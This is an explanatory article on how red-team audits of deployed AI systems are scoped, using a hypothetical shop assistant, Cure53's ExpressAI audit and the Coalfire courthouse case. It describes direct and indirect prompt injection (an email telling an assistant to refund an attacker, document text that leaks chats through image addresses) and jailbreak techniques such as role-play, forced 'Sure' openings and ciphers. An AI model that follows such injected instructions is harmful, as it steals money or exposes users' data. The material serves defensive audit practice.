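# Red-team audits of deployed AI systems: scope, exclusions and what a report can certify

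## What a red-team audit of a deployed AI system is

A red-team audit of a deployed AI system is a commissioned, time-limited attempt to make the system fail while it is in use, followed by a written report. The deployer, the organisation that runs the system, usually commissions the audit. The testers come from outside the team that built the system and act as an attacker would. People who took no part in the test may later rely on the report.

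A deployed AI system consists of a model and the prompts, data, tools, accounts, filters and hosting through which people use it. Many deployers do not train their own models. They pay a model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, for access to one through an interface they do not control.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that answers customers' questions in a chat window on its website. The assistant calls a provider's model over the internet, reads the shop's order database and incoming emails, and can issue refunds of up to $200. For example, a customer might write that her kettle arrived broken and ask for a refund.

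Her message first reaches the *interface*, which is the chat window and the code behind it. The shop controls the interface and decides whether customers must log in, how long a message may be and how many they may send. The shop's software then places the message after the *system prompt*, the standing instructions from the shop's developers, which customers do not normally see. The developers might instruct the model to be polite, to ask for an order number and to offer a refund for damaged goods.

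Next, in *retrieval*, the software looks up the order, searches the mailbox for related messages and adds what it finds to the text for the model. Some systems also have *memory*, a store of notes from earlier conversations. The shop owns the database and the mailbox but does not write everything in them, since anyone who knows the address can send an email. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists the power to alter such material as an attacker capability called "resource control".

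The bundle of text goes to the *model* on the provider's servers, which returns an answer. The provider controls the weights (the numbers that training produced), the safety training and when a new version replaces an old one. The shop chooses which model to call and adjusts a few settings. *Filters* block some of the text going into and coming out of the model, using either lists of forbidden words or trained classifiers, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The provider may run filters that the shop can neither see nor switch off, and the shop can add its own.

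If the answer contains a correctly formatted refund request, the shop's software passes it to a *tool*, code through which the model's output can cause something outside the conversation. The shop writes this tool, which calls a payment company's service and returns the result to the model to use in its reply. The refund goes out under an *identity*, an account whose *permissions* the shop has granted. If the refund code enforces the 200-dollar limit, the limit holds whatever the model writes, but a limit stated only in the system prompt holds for as long as the model follows the prompt. *Hosting* means the machines all this runs on. The shop rents servers for its own code from a cloud company, and the provider runs the model on its own servers or someone else's.

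A test of the model alone covers one of these parts. After a workshop in December 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) reported that most red-teaming exercises look at single models in isolation. In its example, an app's model exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine, and attacks on the model will not expose failures that arise in the exchange. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes the same criticism and recommends that red teams work on whole systems as well as models, starting when a product is first conceived. A red-team audit of a deployed system examines the whole system, but it starts only after the system is in use.

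### Access, prompt injection and jailbreaks

Testers can start with different amounts of knowledge about their target. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows the whole machine-learning system, including the model's weights; a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how it works inside; and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. In a deployed system, testers may know some parts better than others. The shop can give its testers the system prompt, the tool code and a staff account, but not the provider's weights, which it doesn't have, so the overall test is grey-box at most. Inside knowledge saves testers time but makes it harder for them to test as an outsider would. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual for conventional computer systems, therefore advises teams that will test from both outside and inside to do the outside test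 first. Keeping the weights secret protects a model only partially, because some attacks developed on models with public weights also work on models that attackers can reach only through a provider's interface.

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. It works because data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel. NIST likens this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might tell a shop's assistant that the refund policy has changed and every complaint now earns 200 dollars. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material the model will read later. He might send the shop an email that looks like a delivery query but includes a line telling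 the assistant to refund his order. If the software retrieves that email when another customer asks about a parcel, the model may follow the instruction.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce, such as its refusal to give instructions for a crime. NIST divides the manual techniques into two families. One exploits the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, by asking it to play a character without rules or to begin its answer with "Sure". The other puts the request into a form that safety training did not cover but that the model can still interpret, such as a cipher or a less common language. Injected text can contain a jailbreak, but a thief does not need one to obtain a 150-dollar refund from the shop through an email, because the assistant is meant to issue such refunds and no restriction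 on content forbids them. A provider could therefore make its model far more resistant to jailbreaks without making this theft any harder.

### Where the term comes from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the red and blue of team names to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In Cold War simulations for the US government, the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. The military term came to cover devil's advocates as well as people playing the enemy, as in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. The National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s. In 1996 Sandia, a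 US national laboratory, founded a team that attacked the systems of large companies and government agencies. In Sandia's *Keep telling yourself*, the team's leader, Ruth Duggan, reported "specific weaknesses in every system". AI developers borrowed the term from computer security, and in 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. CSET observes that many people now think of an AI red team as a group that prompts a model until it produces something unwanted.

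### How it differs from other assessments

Sellers and buyers use these names loosely. The table separates five kinds of assessment by what the assessors look at, what they measure it against and what they hand over.

| Assessment | Object | Criterion | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team audit | A system in use, within an agreed scope | Whether testers can bring about specified kinds of harm or failure | A report of findings and of the conditions of the test |
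| Penetration test | Networks, applications and their defences | Whether testers can get past the security features | A report of vulnerabilities, with risk ratings and fixes |
| Benchmark evaluation | Usually a model alone | Performance on a fixed set of prompts | A score that allows comparison between models |
| Compliance audit | Policies, records, settings and controls | The requirements of a law, contract or standard | A statement of where the organisation conforms and where it does not |
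| Certification | A named product or organisation | A named standard | A certificate for a stated period |

A red-team audit most closely resembles a penetration test, which NIST's 2008 guide defines as security testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. The guide divides the test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. A red-team audit can follow the same phases, but it covers more kinds of failure. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, included harmful or discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws that AI red-teaming looks for. If a shop deployed an AI assistant, a penetration tester would try to break into the order database. A red-team auditor would also record any conversation in which the assistant gave out another customer's address, even if the conversation was friendly and no password was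 compromised.

An older way to distinguish red-team assessments from other security assessments is by the kind of adversary. Sandia's *Assessment Choices*, a fact sheet from the 2000s, recommended a penetration test for clients who wanted to know whether and how someone could breach their security, and a security audit for those who had to check compliance. It reserved the red-team assessment for custom or critical systems with capable or adaptive adversaries. Sandia also complained that the field had no common vocabulary, which is still a fair description.

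A benchmark uses the same prompts for every model, while a red team can change its next attempt based on the model's last answer. One benchmark cited by Ofcom, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. When the social media company Snap hired outside hackers through the firm HackerOne to attack its AI features, it gave them about a hundred descriptions of forbidden images and paid for each vulnerability they found. A member of Snap's safety team said that many of the hackers knew little about AI and got round the filters through creativity and persistence.

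This freedom makes audits harder to compare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome considerably. Two teams could therefore report different findings on the same unaltered assistant. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. Many policy documents give it a larger role.

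A compliance audit relies mostly on reading policies, logs and settings, which NIST calls examination, rather than on attacking the system. The auditor might check whether the shop has a written refund policy and reviews who can change the assistant's permissions. According to NIST's guide, testing is less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. A system can still pass a compliance audit and be attacked successfully. Certification adds a body that compares the audit evidence with a standard and attests to the result.

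### The objection that red-teaming is not an audit

Some practitioners would reject the phrase "red-team audit". Feffer and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Wood and Duggan of the Sandia team, *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts*, for the view that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one risks reducing the information people share about possible vulnerabilities. The paper drew on red-team work for five projects and recommended the method above all for systems still in development, when designers can easily make changes. On this view the red team works for the designers, and an engineer who expects to be graded rather than helped has a reason not to tell the testers which module worries her.

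The objection is right about audits that end in a pass or a fail. In "red-team audit", the word "audit" has a narrower meaning. It refers to the arrangement around the test, in which outsiders do the testing, both sides agree in writing on what the testers may attack, and the report has to make sense to readers who were not there. A red-team audit has no pass mark and no standard to conform to. But the pressure that Wood and Duggan feared remains, because a company that expects to show the report to an insurer or a large customer has a motive to keep its weakest components away from the testers. The word "audit" may also encourage a misreading that CSET describes, in which people hear that a company will red-team a model for safety and take this as an assurance that the model will be safe.

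Feffer and colleagues criticise red-teaming as vaguely defined. They compared six public exercises, on systems that included GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found that the aims ranged from specific national-security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers included hand-picked experts, crowdworkers and other language models. The organisers of only three exercises published specific examples of what went wrong. They argue that presenting such loosely defined red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater". They propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after the work, including which version of the model the team will test, what resources the team has, who will see the report and who is in charge of the repairs.

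### The documents of an engagement

Four documents describe most of a commercial engagement. The *statement of work* is the contract, which managers and lawyers on both sides read for the task, dates and fee. The *rules of engagement* set out what the testers may do, whom they must call and when they must stop. They usually include or refer to the scope, the written list of what the test covers. RMA Security's *Rules of Engagement Template*, a small consultancy's form, has fields for the client, lead tester, dates and systems in scope, and leaves the final terms to the statement of work. The testers keep the rules of engagement at hand, and the shop's operations staff should too, so that they know a burst of odd refund requests is part of the test.

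Executives read the *report*'s summary, engineers read its findings, and customers, insurers or regulators may receive a shortened version. The *Penetration Testing Standard Template* from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority requires the report to include at least an executive summary, the target assets, the attack vectors, a timeline, the tests performed, the challenges and the detailed findings with recommendations. It also requires an action plan for carrying out the recommendations.

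After the shop makes its repairs, the testers can repeat the attacks that succeeded and record in a *retest letter* which of them still work. The engineers use the letter to close their list of open faults, and the shop may forward it to a customer who asks for proof of the repairs. The letter covers only the repeated attacks, so a customer who receives it without the report cannot tell what else the testers tried during the audit.

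## How the scope of an engagement is set

A red-team audit can find only what its scope lets the testers look for, so the deployer and the testers agree on the scope before any attack begins. According to HackerOne's client guide, *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, scoping takes about a week and testing 15 or 30 days. In the October 2026 version of the security company Hacken's manual, *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, Ajayi lists the decisions the two sides have to make.

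### From unacceptable outcomes to stop conditions

The deployer begins by writing down what it wants to protect and what must not happen to it. The shop wants to protect its money and its customers' addresses and orders, and to limit its bill from the model provider, which charges by the amount of text. It might list four unacceptable outcomes: the assistant refunds money to someone not entitled to it, tells one customer about another, runs up a huge provider bill overnight, or promises a returns policy the shop does not have. Each of these is specific enough to check. Two people who read the refund log will agree on whether the wrong person got the money, but they could disagree about whether the assistant is "secure".

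An outcome the shop leaves off the list may never appear in the report. Ajayi tests for misinformation, bias and unsafe content only where they break a requirement both sides agreed on. A jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability only if it crosses an agreed security boundary or enables a concrete harm. If the shop forgets to list the invented returns policy, a tester who sees the assistant promise a 90-day return window might note it as a quality issue, or might ignore it and go back to testing refunds.

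Next, someone diagrams how data moves through the system and marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parties or components that the deployer trusts to different degrees. The shop's diagram has at least four: customers' messages come in through the chat window, strangers' emails come in through the mailbox, order details go out to the provider's servers, and the model's output goes to the refund tool, which pays out money based on that output. At each boundary the testers have a question to answer, such as whether a stranger's email can change what the assistant does in somebody else's conversation.

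Ajayi wants the scope to distinguish the model from the application, retrieval and memory, the software that directs the model's steps, tools, identity checks, outside providers and hosting. He warns against assuming that a safeguard in one layer protects another. The shop's login page does not protect against a stranger's email. The refund code's 200-dollar limit blocks a 500-dollar refund, but an attacker can still request 150 dollars forty times unless the shop also limits the number of refunds.

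The drawing also helps the shop choose which attackers to consider, because it shows what each one can reach. The shop might pick an anonymous visitor, a logged-in customer and an outsider who can only send email, and leave dishonest employees to a separate review. These choices determine the attack classes. The outsider has to use indirect prompt injection, while the logged-in customer can also try to read other people's orders.

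Security firms sell ready-made lists of attack classes, and a buyer can easily pick the wrong one. HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest* comes in two versions. The add-on is for products in which AI is a side feature, such as a chat or summary function, and covers six problems, including prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and runaway consumption of resources. The standalone version also covers poisoned data, weaknesses in the retrieval index and "excessive agency", meaning that the model has more power to act than it should. A shop might buy the add-on for the chat assistant on its website because the chat window looks like a side feature. But if the assistant can issue refunds on its own, HackerOne's criteria call for the standalone test, because the assistant's output directly triggers a transaction. The add-on omits excessive agency, so it would not test whether the assistant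 should have that power.

The two sides then list the components. Ajayi asks clients for the versions of the model and its safeguards, the system prompts, the sampling settings (which control how much the model's answers vary), the permissions of every tool and the actions that need a person's approval. If the list said only "support assistant", nobody could tell a year later whether the testers had attacked the version then in use. HackerOne tells clients to name any third-party AI services in the workflow and to state what is out of scope. If the shop's newsletter software shares the mailbox and the list does not mention it, testers have to guess whether to attack it, and they may guess differently.

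Testers also need a system to attack, which can be production, the system that customers use, or a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. In a properly isolated staging copy, testers cannot refund real money or expose a real address. HackerOne recommends a staging copy that mirrors production, with as few updates as possible during the test so that researchers can reproduce what they find. Ajayi allows testing in production only with explicit written authorisation.

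Testing in staging is less realistic than testing in production. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, note that only a deployed system has all its protections in place, including those that detect abuse and respond to it. The shop's fraud team may watch refunds in production but not in staging, so a theft that succeeds in staging might have set off an alarm in production. Staging can also hide faults. If its database holds twenty invented customers with different surnames, nobody will notice that the assistant confuses customers who share a surname.

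Access and budget depend on each other, since testers who have to work out the system prompt may spend days on it. To estimate the hours for its penetration test, HackerOne asks how many AI functions and agents the system has, whether it uses retrieval, how its behaviour differs between kinds of user and how many requests it accepts. The limit on requests restricts how many attacks the testers can try. Suppose the shop allows 2,000 messages a day for ten days, or 20,000 in all. If an attack takes five messages and the testers run it ten times because the model's answers vary, each attack uses 50 messages and the budget covers 400 attacks. With three kinds of attacker and four unacceptable outcomes, that leaves about 33 attacks for each combination.

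The scope also needs to define what counts as a successful attack. Ajayi tells testers not to infer damage from the model's words alone, because an assistant can write that it has refunded 180 dollars when no money has moved. Testers should confirm a refund by finding its entry in the refund log. He also has them record how often an attack works and how often ordinary requests produce the same result. If honest customers receive wrong refunds as often as attackers do, the assistant is unreliable and the attack adds little to the risk.

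The last decision is what should make the testers stop. For example, they might have to stop if they find a real customer's details in a staging database that should hold only invented ones. Ajayi puts these stop conditions in the rules of engagement, along with cost limits, evidence handling and clean-up.

### A scope for the shop's assistant

After these steps, the shop and its testers might agree on the following page.

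| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable outcomes | The assistant refunds money to someone not entitled to it, reveals one customer's data to another, runs up more than $500 in provider charges in a day, or promises terms the shop does not offer |
| In scope | Chat window and its code; system prompt, version 14; order lookup and mailbox search, version 3.2; refund tool, version 2.1, and its account; the shop's own filters; the provider's model at the version and settings the shop uses, but only through chat and email |
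| Out of scope | The provider's servers and internal controls; the payment company; the cloud host; employees; flooding the website with traffic |
| Attackers | Anonymous visitor; logged-in customer; outsider who can only send email |
| Attacks | Direct and indirect prompt injection; attempts to read other customers' orders; repeated refunds; requests that drive up costs |
| Environment | Staging copy with 500 invented customers, a test mailbox and a payment simulator; the fraud team's alerts do not run here |
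| Access | Two testers, who start with only the chat window and the mailbox's address and receive the system prompt, tool code and logs on day three |
| Dates and budget | 1–12 June, ten working days, 2,000 messages a day; three of the 20 person-days go to targets that the testers choose among the shop's systems |
| Success criteria | The log or transcript shows an unacceptable outcome; the testers repeat the attack ten times and report how often it works |
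| Stop conditions | Real customer data appears, a payment leaves the simulator, or the provider suspends the account; the testers then phone the shop's on-call engineer |

Nearly every message from the testers will reach the provider's model, but the shop has no authority to permit an attack on the provider's servers.

### The target of evaluation

Evaluators of conventional software had to draw such boundaries long before language models. In the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the *target of evaluation* is the product that evaluators examine, within exact boundaries. The vendor supplies a document called the security target, which identifies the product and sets out the threats, the security requirements and the vendor's assumptions about the product's surroundings. One assumption might be that only trusted staff can reach the machine.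 An evaluation based on that assumption can be correct but of little use to a customer whose office is open to visitors.

In the 1990s, the US government evaluated Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses, under an older set of criteria known as the Orange Book. Lent (1995) reported in *C2 Certification* that the National Security Agency's National Computer Security Center had rated version 3.5 with Service Pack 3 at level C2, which required a system to identify its users, control access to files and keep a protected audit record.

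Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* describes an evaluation of Windows NT 4.0 servers and workstations in six roles, both on networks and standing alone. Reports that the C2 rating applied only to a computer without a network connection are therefore wrong for that version. They may well be right for version 3.5, whose rating would then have been nearly irrelevant to an office that shared files. Microsoft's emphasis on networking in the later announcement is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

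A better-documented weakness of version 3.5 involved the floppy disk drive. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs communications for the US military, hired the firm I-NET to review the system independently. GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) quotes parts of the resulting report. I-NET praised the network security but concluded that the "boot floppy vulnerability" left Windows NT unable to provide the features C2 required. Someone who starts a computer from a floppy disk can load a different operating system and bypass Windows NT's password and file permission checks. The agency's chief information officer told GCN that she did not know of this conclusion, that she had approved the installations and that her agency looked to the NSA for authority.

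The rating and the review do not necessarily conflict. Microsoft's *C2 Evaluation* describes a rating as the degree of security a product can provide "when properly configured and used". A defender of the rating could say that proper use includes keeping strangers away from the disk drive. But people who ran Windows NT in a shared office needed protection from those strangers, and many would have assumed that a government security rating covered this.

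Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* specifies the evaluated system as Windows NT 4.0 with Service Pack 6a and one additional security patch, on hardware that included four models of Compaq Proliant server. Microsoft also gave administrators a checklist for reproducing the networked configuration. An administrator who skipped the extra patch was running a different system from the one evaluated.

Even then, the rating applied to the product, not to any office's installation of it. Lent called the award a certification and expected it to help Windows NT in the federal market. Microsoft insisted in *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* that no operating system is ever C2 certified, because certification applies to one installation with its own hardware, software and surroundings. A red-team audit of the shop's assistant also examines one installation, but a precise list of what to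 test can still leave out something important. If the list gave version numbers for the chat window, the system prompt and the refund tool but omitted the mailbox, the audit would not test for the email theft.

### Cure53's audit of ExpressAI

ExpressAI is a chat service from the VPN company ExpressVPN, which advertises it as private by design. The service encrypts conversations and processes them in enclaves, parts of a server that the hardware isolates from the rest. The processor signs a statement of which code an enclave is running, and a user's browser can check the statement before trusting the enclave. This procedure is called attestation. In February 2026 ExpressVPN approached Cure53, a Berlin security firm, which tested the service in March.

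*Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a penetration test and source code audit divided into five work packages. Five senior testers spent 22 working days on it within two calendar weeks, so the 22 days must be their combined total. They had white-box access, including source code and documentation, and ExpressVPN gave them the address of a staging copy.

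| Work package | What the testers examined | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application in the browser and its encryption | 3, one of them High |
| 2 | Backend services and login logic | 5, two of them High |
| 3 | Enclave and attestation | None |
| 4 | Cryptography and key management | 1 |
| 5 | Host servers, Amazon cloud settings and access permissions | 10 |

The testers counted 19 findings and classed six as vulnerabilities and 13 as general weaknesses, which are harder to exploit. They rated three of the vulnerabilities High, the second-highest grade on Cure53's scale. The third package's count is zero because of how the findings were filed. All three High findings affected the enclaves or their attestation, but they appear under other packages.

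One finding rated High was in the browser's attestation check. The code marked every enclave as trusted without comparing its fingerprint with a known good value, and it never verified the processor's signature. An attacker with access to the backend could have substituted malicious code, and users' browsers would have accepted it. ExpressVPN fixed the fault during the test and said it was left over from development. Heiderich and colleagues do not record whether customers ever ran that code, and a test on a staging system can easily leave this unknown.

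The second finding rated High was a flaw that let a logged-in user reach internal management functions by disguising part of a web address to get past a blocklist. The testers used the flaw to overwrite an enclave's configuration and cut users off from the model it served. They expected other checks to stop an attacker from then impersonating the enclave.

The third flaw came from mammoth.js, a third-party library that ExpressAI used to read Word documents. The testers built a Word file with a malicious style definition, uploaded it and asked the assistant for an ordinary task such as a summary. When the library read the file, it corrupted settings shared by the whole program. The enclave then lost contact with its own models, which disappeared from the menu. The flaw appeared to be previously unknown, so ExpressVPN could not fix it just by installing an update. The testers recommended locking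 the shared settings when the program starts, and later confirmed that the problem was gone.

The other three vulnerabilities were less serious. The service mixed the same value, called a salt, into every user's password before encryption, which lets an attacker test guesses against many people at once. The code for reading certificates accepted malformed ones, and any user of a host server could read the login details for a monitoring service.

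ExpressVPN fixed 13 of the 19 findings, and two were false positives. One of the false positives shows how a budget narrows a scope. The testers found three versions of a script for launching virtual machines and could not tell which one ExpressVPN used. They reported the possible weakness and left it there because a full investigation did not seem worth the time. The files turned out to be no longer in use.

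The company declined to fix the remaining four:

- The host servers did not restrict outgoing traffic, which would make it easier for an intruder to send data out. ExpressVPN replied that an intrusion was extremely unlikely.
- The virtual machines on those servers had the same weakness, and the company gave the same reply.
- The servers did not restrict look-ups of internet addresses, which an intruder can use to smuggle data out. ExpressVPN considered such a restriction unnecessary and thought that future features might need the look-ups.
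- The encryption lacked forward secrecy, so someone who learned a user's password might be able to decrypt old chats. ExpressVPN said this was a deliberate choice that lets users return to stored chats. Cure53 still recommended making forward secrecy a design goal, since passwords are often weak and tend to leak.

None of the five packages included a test of how the models answer hostile prompts. The scope mentions "resilience against injection and abuse vectors", but the methodology explains this as conventional injection into databases, system commands and message queues. The testers came closest when they checked whether database queries written by the model were safe to run and reviewed the link between the enclave and the software that runs the models. They don't describe any attempt to jailbreak a model, extract a system prompt or hide instructions in a document.

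A scope built around encryption makes sense for a service that sells privacy, and Cure53 limited its conclusion accordingly, finding that the product "meets its stated privacy objectives". But hostile prompts can threaten privacy too. The attack with the Word file relied on the file's structure, but a stranger could also write a document whose text tells the model to copy the conversation into the address of an image. If the user asked for a summary and the chat window loaded that image, the conversation would go to the stranger's server. HackerOne includes this kind of image injection among its test cases. The ExpressAI audit does not establish whether the attack would work on that product.

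### How OpenAI, HackerOne and Hacken choose what to test

At OpenAI, internal teams usually set the first priorities, according to Ahmad and colleagues, because they have seen the early evaluation results and know what the new model should be able to do. Outside experts then narrow or broaden the list. For GPT-4, the company prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Ideally, each area comes with a question about who might harm whom, and how.

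Ahmad and colleagues also allow for failures that nobody anticipated. In exploratory campaigns, testers often get open-ended instructions and may test the model as they choose. Red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech function revealed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, a failure few people would have thought to list in advance. The paper gives such examples but does not compare OpenAI's method with other ways of choosing scope, so it does not establish that the method finds more failures.

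HackerOne starts with a workshop, led by a member of its staff, in which the client's managers and engineers name their "nightmare scenarios" and the group turns these into a test plan with success criteria. The rewards then influence which flaws testers look for. HackerOne recommends paying at least 3,000 to 5,000 dollars for a critical flaw and 200 to 500 dollars for a minor one. For safety problems, it suggests fixed prizes for specified outputs, such as 250 dollars for making the system generate an image that contains blood. A researcher who can earn 5,000 dollars for finding a way to steal a refund has little reason to spend a day looking for misleading advice about returns if there is no prize for it.

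Before choosing attacks in the Hacken method, Ajayi documents the components, data flows, identities and outside providers, and then ranks scenarios by likelihood and impact. The method is also the most formal about permission, requiring explicit written authorisation for testing on real users, destructive use of tools, social engineering and attempts to copy a model. It excludes physical testing by default.

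The shop would probably get a different scope from each method. People in a workshop on nightmares would quickly name refund theft and leaked addresses, but they might miss the mailbox if none of them thought of email as a way in. An inventory would include the mailbox along with many components that hardly matter. With OpenAI's approach, the scope would depend on whom the shop invited, and an expert in retail fraud would be a good choice. The shop could combine the methods, using the inventory to find where a feared event could start and the fears to decide which parts of the inventory deserve the most time.

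### Who draws the boundary

In all three approaches, the organisation under test strongly influences the scope. The deployer usually also pays for the audit, chooses the testers and decides who may see the report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessors at the companies building the most capable models work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and that the companies can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Assessors who want access to a company's next model have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

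This can bias the scope even when everyone acts honestly. The shop's developers may suggest the chat window because they know it well after months of work on it. Leaving out the mailbox makes the test cheaper, and the testers would like a contract next year, so they do not insist on including it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets an organisation meet a commitment in form but not in substance. Readers are also less likely to notice a biased scope than a biased finding, because a missing test leaves no evidence for another tester to check.

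Support for this argument comes mostly from other industries. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors who competed for their clients' business gradually began rubber-stamping. They do not measure how payment affects the scope of AI assessments. Some of the authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies and would gain influence from stronger rules. The argument is still plausible, but nobody yet knows how large the bias is.

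One argument for letting the deployer set the scope is that it knows the system and its risks best. OpenAI gives this reason for letting internal teams set the first priorities, and it also applies to the shop. The shop knows which frauds it has suffered, which software it plans to replace next month and which employee can approve a large refund. Outsiders who chose the scope alone might spend half their ten days on parts that no thief would target. The shop also loses money when someone steals a refund, so it has good reason to want that weakness found.

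That last point is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. If the assistant reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, the customer suffers far more than the shop. The shop also has less reason to welcome a serious finding if an insurer or a large customer will read the report. The shop's knowledge is therefore a good reason to let it propose the scope, but not to let it decide alone what to leave out.

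The ExpressAI audit gives some support to each side. Heiderich and colleagues called the scope "well-prepared and clear", and their report includes the four findings that ExpressVPN refused to fix, so commissioning an audit does not guarantee a flattering report. They do not explain why the audit included no hostile prompts. ExpressVPN may have tested the models separately, or nobody may have raised the subject.

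One remedy is to let testers widen the scope as they learn more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to follow up important problems that appear only during the work. A fixed fee limits this freedom, so the shop's page reserves three person-days for it. If the client refuses an extension, the testers can at least record the refusal. Brundage and colleagues also want every report to list its exclusions and the reason for each, such as lack of time or denial of access, and they want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason.

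Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient tester. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several assessment organisations founded in December 2025, has proposed a baseline called AEF-1, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its own testing agreements. Standard terms can guarantee testers minimum access and the right to report certain facts, but the list of components has to be set separately because a retailer and a hospital need different lists.

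AEF-1 also requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they assess. Auditing rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A testing firm with hundreds of small clients like the shop would easily stay below that. Firms that specialise in the most advanced models might not, because so few companies build them. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk but does not remove the pressure on the tester.

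A more drastic remedy is to have someone else pay. Brundage and colleagues discuss insurers, funds run by regulators, levies on the industry and large business customers. They favour looking closely at insurers and regulators, but recommend no particular model yet because the evidence is thin. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it wants an accurate assessment. But a different payer would also neglect some risks. An insurer that covered the shop against refund fraud would insist on testing the mailbox, but it might not care about bad returns advice if the policy did not cover it.

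HackerOne's bounties pay researchers more when the system fails. This conflicts with the principle, which Brundage and colleagues endorse, that payment should not depend on an audit's results. The bounties do counter the temptation to go easy on the client, but the client still decides which failures earn a reward.

None of these remedies lets testers attack another company's component. Ajayi requires explicit written authorisation before anyone tests a third-party service, and the shop cannot give that authorisation on its model provider's behalf.

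## Why third-party model providers are usually left out

The line "model provider: out of scope" can mean three different things. It can exclude the provider's infrastructure (its servers, networks and staff). It can exclude the inside of the model (the weights and the training that produced them). Or it can exclude the model's behaviour in the deployer's application, in which case the audit doesn't test, for example, what a shop's assistant does after it reads a hostile email.

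The usual reasons for leaving a provider out are good reasons to exclude its infrastructure and, for most deployers, the model's internals, but they are much weaker reasons to exclude the model's behaviour. The shop's scope page excludes the infrastructure but includes the model's behaviour, as long as testers reach the model through chat or email. It does not mention the weights, which the shop does not have. A less careful shop might exclude the provider in one line without noticing that this also excludes the model's behaviour.

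### Authority and the Coalfire arrests

Red-team audits usually leave out third-party model providers because a business that uses a provider's model has no right to permit an attack on the provider's servers.

Two testers in Iowa went to jail in 2019 over a less obvious version of this problem. The state's judicial branch had hired Coalfire, a Colorado security firm, to test buildings and computer systems at its courts. After midnight on 11 September, Coalfire's Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn got into the Dallas County courthouse and set off an alarm. The sheriff's office arrested them, and they faced burglary charges and bail of $100,000, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020).

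The two men had a letter of authorisation from the state courts. County officials considered it invalid because the county, not the state, owned the courthouse, according to KGLO's local news report *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*.

State senators held a hearing three weeks after the arrests, and the summary in the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) shows how the gap arose. The sheriff's office guarded the courthouse, which also housed county offices unrelated to the courts, and nobody had told the county about the test. Coalfire had drafted the contract from the documents of a 2015 job, and the courts' lawyers had not reviewed it. In 2015 the courts had told Coalfire that they did not control the courthouses, but they may not have repeated this in 2019. The new contract listed areas of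 the state's Judicial Building that the testers had to avoid, but none in the county courthouses.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the test could take place at night. Court officials told the senators that they had not expected anyone to enter at night, and that the contract required their approval for tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., which they did not know of anyone requesting. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) maintains that the client specifically asked the pair to focus on covert entry after hours. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm that investigated for the courts found the contract ambiguous and saw no deception by either party. The investigators thought the worst failure was that nobody had considered the counties. They said the courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw, such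 as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but it was unclear whether this extended to the rest of the building.

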